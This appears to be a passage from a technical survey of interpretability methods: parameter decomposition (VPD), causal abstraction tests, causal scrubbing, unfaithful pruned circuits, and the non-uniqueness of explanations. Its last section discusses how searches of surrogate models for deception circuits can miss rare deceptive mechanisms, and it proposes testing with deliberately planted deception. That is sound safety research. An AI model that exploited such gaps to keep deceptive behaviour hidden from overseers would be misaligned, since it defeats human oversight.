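When the researchers replaced all four MLPs, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders with the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting those parts. This comparison favours VPD, because only VPD had been trained to match the model's final output, so the researchers also trained transcoders to match it. Some of these beat VPD, but only under the conditions they had been trained for. Transcoders trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when tested on those activations, but by about 2.9 to 3.5 when each one received activations altered by the transcoders before it. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42.

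VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting, where a larger transcoder replaces one general feature with several narrow ones. Transcoders with eight times as many features available used nearly all of them. VPD always used 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents, even when the number available varied from half to four times the usual amount.

A second test is less convincing. In a small transcoder, 57% of features had more than one close match in a larger transcoder, compared with 2.7% of subcomponents for VPD. But VPD's subcomponents often have no close match in another run, so few could have had more than one.

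### Attention spread over several heads

Unlike transcoders, VPD also splits the query and key matrices, so it can help to explain why one token attends to another. Leaving aside the adjustment for distance, each head's score for attention from token $t$ to token $t'$ is

$$\sum_{c,c'} (V_{Q,c} \cdot x_t)\,(U_{Q,c} \cdot U_{K,c'})\,(V_{K,c'} \cdot x_{t'})$$

where $x_t$ is what the layer reads at token $t$, and $Q$ and $K$ mark the query and key subcomponents. Each pair of subcomponents makes its own contribution to the score.

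In the model's second layer, one such pair is needed on nearly every token and directs attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. Deleting its query subcomponent greatly reduced this attention in every head that showed it, while deleting any other query subcomponent had no visible effect. The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent for punctuation and line breaks, and this pair directs attention to the most recent boundary in the text. Someone studying the heads one at a time would see parts of both behaviours in each head.

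### Predicting "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. In a first search without an adversary, Bushnaq and colleagues found only six subcomponents behind this prediction. Four carry the female gender of "princess" to "lost" through the first layer's MLP and the last layer's attention. The other two, in the third layer's MLP, respond to the verb and make an object pronoun more likely.

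With only these six subcomponents, the probability of "her" rises from the full model's 0.586 to 0.895. But when an adversary chose which of the other subcomponents to restore, it fell below 0.0005. The six are enough to produce the word, but they leave out the parts that suppress competing predictions. Searching with an adversary gave 150 subcomponents, including close counterparts of the same two pathways, and raised the worst case to 0.443. Nobody has explained all 150. This larger circuit also overstates the model's confidence, giving "her" a probability of 1.000 when everything else is deleted, because the search rewarded a high probability for "her" rather than a match with the full model.

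In a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers say such results cast doubt on most other methods for finding circuits, which don't use an adversary. That concern seems reasonable for claims that a circuit is complete. It matters less for claims that a circuit contains something the model uses, because the stricter search still found the two pathways. Deleting the subcomponent that delivers the female information also changed the original model's top prediction to "his".

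### Editing the model by hand

Because a subcomponent is part of the original weights, people can edit it directly. Bushnaq and colleagues chose one that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and replaced its output direction with the one that makes the model predict "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

They compared the manual edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method. LoRA trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the edit. With only 10 examples, it had fewer side effects near emoticons but more in other text. The researchers say they picked a favourable case. They also used the subcomponent to find LoRA's training examples, so the baseline benefited from the decomposition too. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project, fine-tuned the same model through its subcomponents. Its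 results improved when the author trained just the subcomponent whose description mentioned only German.

### Larger models

The forum post describes the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but early outside tests, including Yan and colleagues' comparison with SWD, are discouraging. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) used VPD and their own method, ASPD, to decompose one matrix in each of three models. They asked a language model to identify which of five texts did not activate a component, a task where random guessing is right 20% of the time. They also deleted components to change a chosen feature, and reported the precision of these edits as a ratio to the precision of deleting random components, so a ratio of 1 means no better than random.

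| Model | VPD: odd text found | ASPD: odd text found | VPD: edit precision | ASPD: edit precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 37% | 68% | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% | 0.9 | 6.7 |

Cao and colleagues argue that the final output of a deep model gives VPD too weak a training signal. ASPD learns to reproduce the output of the weight matrix it is splitting, and ties each component to one feature of the model's activations. Adding the first of these changes to VPD helped only a little. VPD needs a lot of tuning for each new model, which may explain some of the gap between the methods. ASPD also drops VPD's requirement that the output survive arbitrary deletions, so its components are easier to read but have passed a weaker test of whether the network contains them.

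### Whether the components exist

The weights alone don't determine how to split them. A layer that passes two numbers through unchanged can be split into one part for each number, or into one part for their sum and another for their difference. If only one number is nonzero at a time, the first split needs one part per input and the second needs two, so the first scores better on the objective. If the two numbers vary freely, both splits need two parts and score equally. The components therefore depend on the data and the definition of simplicity as well as on the network. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled measure of simplicity. They also say VPD couldn't separate two circuits that the model always uses together.

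This freedom seems to matter in practice. When the researchers decomposed the same model from different random starting points, a subcomponent's best match in another run had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 for both its read and write directions, compared with 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained on the final output were no more consistent, but ordinary per-layer transcoders reached 0.81.

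Braun and colleagues had already written in 2025 of finding a network's mechanisms "if such mechanisms exist". The VPD paper says there may be many equally good decompositions, all mechanistically faithful, and that faithfulness matters more than agreement between runs. If so, a subcomponent can correctly describe something the network does without being the only correct description, and its absence from a decomposition doesn't show that the network lacks the mechanism it describes.

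## Tests of whether a surrogate computes as the network does, from 2021

VPD's random and adversarial masks test whether a network can do without certain parts, but not whether the remaining parts do what people say they do. From 2021, researchers developed general ways to check such claims by changing values inside a network and comparing the effect with what a simpler model predicts.

### Two ways to add three digits

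Suppose one program adds three digits by computing $x + y$ and then adding $z$, and another computes $y + z$ and then adds $x$. They give the same answer on all 1,000 possible inputs, so no fidelity score can distinguish them. Suppose a network also adds three digits perfectly, and a group of its units, at location $L$, seems to store a partial sum. To find out which program describes the network, researchers have to change what is stored at $L$.

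Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, do this with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, replace the activations at $L$ with those from a second input, and let the network finish. They make the same swap in the simple program and compare the outputs. If the program stores $S = x + y$, swapping in the value from $(x', y', z')$ gives

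$$C^{\,S \leftarrow (x',y',z')}(x, y, z) = x' + y' + z$$

For the inputs $(1, 2, 3)$ and $(4, 5, 6)$, the prediction is $4 + 5 + 3 = 12$. A network that stores $x + y$ at $L$ will output 12 after the swap.

One successful swap proves little, however, because a network that stores $y + z$ would output $1 + 5 + 6$, which is also 12. If the second input is $(4, 5, 9)$ instead, the program still outputs 12, but this network outputs 15. The outputs match only when $x$ and $z$ change by the same amount, which happens for 6.7% of random pairs of inputs. The share of swaps for which the outputs match is called interchange intervention accuracy. It would be 6.7% for this network and 100% for one that stores $x + y$, as the program does.

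If the outputs match for every pair of inputs and every variable in the program, the program is a causal abstraction of the network. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides. A probe is a small model trained to read a quantity from activations, and it might find $x + y$ in units the network never uses. Swapping those units' activations would leave the output unchanged, so a description that assigned $x + y$ to them would fail the test.

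Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of words like "every", "no" and "not". A program with a tree structure had generated the correct answers. A network based on BERT was 88% accurate on new examples and partly matched the tree's intermediate steps. An LSTM was only 46% accurate and showed no such match.

A failed test may mean only that researchers tested the wrong locations and missed a structure that is there, as Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) avoids the search for the right locations by training a network to respond to interchange interventions as a chosen program does.

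### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a related test that makes only swaps that should change nothing if the hypothesis is right. Suppose the hypothesis is that $L$ stores $x + y$. While the network processes $(1, 2, 3)$, the test replaces the activations at $L$ with those from another input whose first two digits sum to 3, such as $(0, 3, 8)$. If the hypothesis is right, the output stays at 6. If $L$ instead stores $y + z$, the new value is 11 and the output becomes 12. The test also replaces the activation of every part that is irrelevant under the hypothesis with that part's activation on a random input. It makes as many of these replacements as possible at once, then measures how much of the network's performance remains.

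Redwood Research, an AI safety group, prefers to replace a part's value with its value on another input, rather than with zero or an average, because the claim under test is that the part carries no relevant information. For example, a unit might always output 5, with later units adjusted to expect it. Setting this unit to zero would damage the network even though the unit carries no information. Using its value from another input would leave it at 5.

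The researchers tested an explanation of a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. They claimed that two attention heads check whether the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, while a third checks that the nesting depth never goes negative. They then added claims about how the heads perform these checks. The explanation recovered 88% of the model's performance with the added claims about the first two heads, 84% with those about the third, and 72% with both sets. On this scale, 0% corresponds to randomly shuffled labels.

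The researchers also studied induction, in which a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. The standard account of induction recovered only 35% of a two-layer model's performance. When they allowed information to flow along several more routes, it recovered 86%.

A higher score doesn't always mean a better explanation. A hypothesis that all the information in every activation matters permits no swaps, so it recovers 100% of performance without explaining anything. Scores are therefore useful mainly for comparing hypotheses that are about equally specific.

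False hypotheses can also pass. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tries the method on artificial examples with known answers and finds that errors can cancel. If the swaps lower the loss by 0.2 on half the inputs and raise it by 0.2 on the rest, the average doesn't change. Checking each input separately would reveal these errors. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method also can't separate two features that always occur together in the data. In a discussion of the paper, one commenter regretted calling the method a test, and preferred to say that it derives a strong prediction from a hypothesis for people to compare with the truth.

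One of the method's developers later commented on the original post that nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy scale. The developer added that the group had given up interpretability research partly because of these results, and that others avoid the method because it makes their explanations look bad. Another commenter replied that explanations of small networks for modular arithmetic had held up well under the method. Both may be right, since those networks are toy models.

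### Circuits that pruning creates

People wrote the hypotheses in these tests. When an optimiser searches for a circuit instead, it can find one that performs the task in a way the network does not. Drori's February 2026 study, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, gives clear examples.

Drori trained two-layer transformers on simple stories, following the weight-sparse method of Gao and colleagues, then pruned them to get circuits for narrow tasks. In one task, the model completes "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". The pruning is trained to keep as few nodes as possible while the circuit still does well on the task. Gao and colleagues hold the pruned nodes at their average values, but Drori set them to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits. As in the original work, sparse models mostly had smaller circuits than a dense one, and the circuits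 looked readable.

Drori then replaced the task with a nonsense one, in which the right answer was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Drori finds this difference somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very few for a behaviour that the model would not be expected to learn.

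This was possible because pruning optimised the circuit for accuracy on the task, whereas an explanation needs fidelity to the model. If the circuit had been required to match the model's own predictions, the result on the nonsense task could not have occurred.

The circuits for real tasks were misleading too. The pronoun circuit does not show that the original model attends selectively to the person's name. In that model, one attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit contains that head but none of the nodes that direct its attention, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the only signals left for the head to read are strong on names and close to zero elsewhere.

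Some nodes also have different roles in the circuit than in the original model. One is negative on female names in the circuit but positive on male names in the original model. Another marks questions in the circuit and helps choose between a question mark and a full stop. In the original model, its value at the end of a sentence doesn't indicate whether the sentence is a question. A label based on either node's role in the circuit would therefore be wrong for the original model.

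The last experiment tested the circuits on new inputs. The prompts had the form "when rita was at the house, alex hugged", and the right answer was the pronoun for the first person, here "her". Drori pruned only on prompts in which the two people had opposite genders. Two rules give the right answer on all of those prompts: give the pronoun for the first person, or give the opposite of the pronoun for the second. When both people are men, the first rule correctly gives "him" and the second gives "her".

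The model was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender ones, so it must mostly have followed the first rule. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached a low loss. Many of the 77 resulting circuits followed the other rule, giving the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts. Pruning to match the model's predictions would not have prevented this, because both rules give the same answers on the prompts used for pruning. The simplified transformers of Friedman and colleagues also diverged from their originals on new inputs, but many of Drori's circuits followed a different rule altogether.

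Layer normalisation, which divides activations by their overall size, may cause part of the problem. Pruning makes the activations smaller, so the division amplifies the few contributions that remain. When Drori fixed the divisors at their values in the original model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. These circuits did better on same-gender prompts in the model described above but worse in a smaller model, so fixing the divisors doesn't fully solve the problem.

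Drori cautions that the results show a flaw in the pruning algorithm but are little evidence of whether training with sparse weights is worthwhile. Using averages instead of zeros might also have given more faithful circuits, though the pronoun task would have needed about 100 more nodes. The experiments therefore show that a small circuit with a low loss is weak evidence about the model, but not that the circuits published by Gao and colleagues are wrong.

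In a reply to the post, a researcher working on parameter decomposition reported similar effects and recommended adversarial ablation, as in VPD. Adversarial ablation should expose the nonsense circuit, because an adversary could restore the discarded nodes that normally predict "he" or "she", and this would presumably ruin the circuit. The reply gives no results for Drori's circuits.

### When several explanations fit

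Even without such flaws, a method may have to choose among several explanations that fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* analyses this as a problem of statistical estimation. An explanation is an estimate from limited data, and its error is

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

where $q$ is a question about the network, drawn from a chosen distribution $\mu$. The network's true answer is $q(\mathfrak{C})$, the answer according to explanation $e$ is $S_e(q)$, and $D$ measures the difference. If one explanation has a lower error than all others, the task is identifiable. Otherwise more data won't settle the matter, and researchers should report the whole set of equally good explanations.

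The paper's smallest example is a network with an input $X$ of 0 or 1, two units $A$ and $B$ that both copy $X$, and an output of 1 if either unit is 1. The table shows the output of the full network and of three circuits, with any missing unit fixed at 0.

| | $X=0$ | $X=1$ | $X=0$, $A$ set to 1 | $X=0$, $B$ set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with $A$ only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
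| Circuit with $B$ only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits are perfect on ordinary inputs. Choosing the smallest doesn't settle which is right, since $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable. The last two columns show interchange interventions, which give a unit the value it would have on the other input. Only the circuit with both units passes them. More tests can rule out explanations but not add any. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal a redundant pathway.

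Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations for networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed whether exactly one of two inputs was on. It contained 85 circuits that each did this perfectly on its own. Each circuit could be consistently read as a set of logic gates in an average of 536 ways, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. The researchers also used interchange interventions to look for matches between the network and two particular programs, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each program.

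The number of readings grew quickly with the size of the network, from a median of 38 with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. No network had just one reading. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one.

These are extreme cases, because a function of two binary inputs has only four values to explain. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few small layers alone, even though a richer task should rule out more explanations. They say that anyone who expects the problem to vanish in large models needs to show why.

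The importance of having a unique explanation is debatable. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues accept that an explanation may only need to help people predict or control a network, in which case several can be equally useful. Uniqueness matters much more when people want to claim that a network lacks a mechanism, because one explanation may leave out what another includes.

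### Random networks as a baseline

The dead salmon in the title comes from a 2009 study. Researchers put the fish in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparently significant activity because the analysis didn't correct for the number of comparisons. The equivalent for a neural network is an explanation of a mechanism that can't be there. The paper turns its proposed comparison with randomised networks into a significance test. With $B$ random copies, it calculates

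$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random copies that score at least as well}\}}{B + 1}$$

If none of 20 copies scores as well as the trained network, $\hat p$ is 1/21, or just under 5%.

This baseline separates what training added from what was already in the input, which can change the conclusion. Probes read the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT much better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than 100 random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. The other layers also contain grammatical information, but much of it is already present in the word embeddings and remains after passing through random layers.

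Drori's nonsense task is a useful complement, because it keeps the trained network but tests the method on a behaviour the network doesn't have. Both checks measure how easily a method finds something when there is nothing to find. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies formal tests to circuits that other researchers had published. Two of these circuits approximated the model about as well with 20% of their connections removed, so they contained parts that the explanation didn't need.

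### When the test itself is too flexible

Interchange interventions need a baseline too. A network may spread $x + y$ across many units, so researchers often apply a reversible transformation to a layer's activations, swap part of the result and transform it back. They usually restrict this transformation, called an alignment map, to linear functions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that without this restriction, any network matches any algorithm perfectly under fairly weak assumptions.

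If each input to the adding network produces different activations, for example, a flexible enough map can identify the input from them and write $x + y$ in one place and $z$ in another. After a swap that leaves 9 and 3 in those places, the map can return any activations that make the network output 12. The network then passes the test even though the map did the addition.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this in experiments. With flexible maps, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange accuracy on choosing the right person's name to complete a sentence, a task they can't do. Simpler maps were enough later in training, which suggests that the complexity of the map needed is some evidence about the network. The proof doesn't apply to the linear maps used in ordinary tests, but those tests assume that the network stores the relevant information linearly, and there is growing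 evidence that some information is stored in other ways.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes causal scrubbing, circuit analysis and interchange interventions within one theory. This makes the tests easier to compare, but people still have to decide which alignment maps to allow.

### Searching a surrogate for deception

In November 2026, Barez and colleagues applied these doubts to safety claims, calling the issue the proxy fidelity problem. A proxy is a surrogate that researchers study in place of the original model. If they search a proxy for deception circuits and find none, the result applies only to the proxy, so Barez and colleagues consider it far from a useful guarantee.

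Incomplete searches can also miss circuits. In their hypothetical example, an analysis covers 30% of a model's computations and finds no deception circuit, but there could be one in the other 70%. They recommend that researchers state what they examined, for example by reporting that they found no such circuit among the nodes and connections with the top 10% of attribution scores. Even careful work can be incomplete. In 2023, researchers published a detailed account of how small networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Other researchers argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed an alternative, and a third account in 2025 showed that both had left something out.

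Barez and colleagues propose two ways to make proxies more trustworthy. One is to treat the proxy as the simple program in an interchange intervention, test whether it matches the original, and train it to match better. The other is to prove an upper limit on how much the proxy's internal computations can differ from the original's, given how well the proxy reconstructs the original's activations. They also want behavioural tests, adversarial evaluation and, where possible, formal verification alongside any analysis of internals.

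Sutter and colleagues' result is an obvious objection to relying on interchange interventions, but it applies less to some proxies than to others. A transcoder's features read and write along fixed directions in the original network's activations, so there is no flexible map that could produce the match by itself. Coverage is a bigger problem. If a model deceives people only in rare situations, random swaps between ordinary prompts will seldom involve the mechanism behind the deception, and a proxy that lacks this mechanism could pass nearly every test.

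The cross-layer transcoder that learned a shortcut in a toy network reconstructed both layers perfectly but skipped one of the network's steps. Perfect reconstruction therefore can't guarantee that a surrogate follows the same steps as the network, so a limit based on reconstruction would need further assumptions.

Confirming that a mechanism exists is easier than ruling one out. If researchers find a deception circuit in the proxy, they can intervene on its counterpart in the original model and see whether the behaviour changes. To test how much evidence a failed search provides, they could train a model to behave deceptively, build the proxy as usual, and have people who don't know what was planted look for it. If the method often missed planted mechanisms, a failed search would be weak evidence that a model has no natural ones. Even a method that usually found planted mechanisms might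 miss natural ones, since planted mechanisms may be easier to find.
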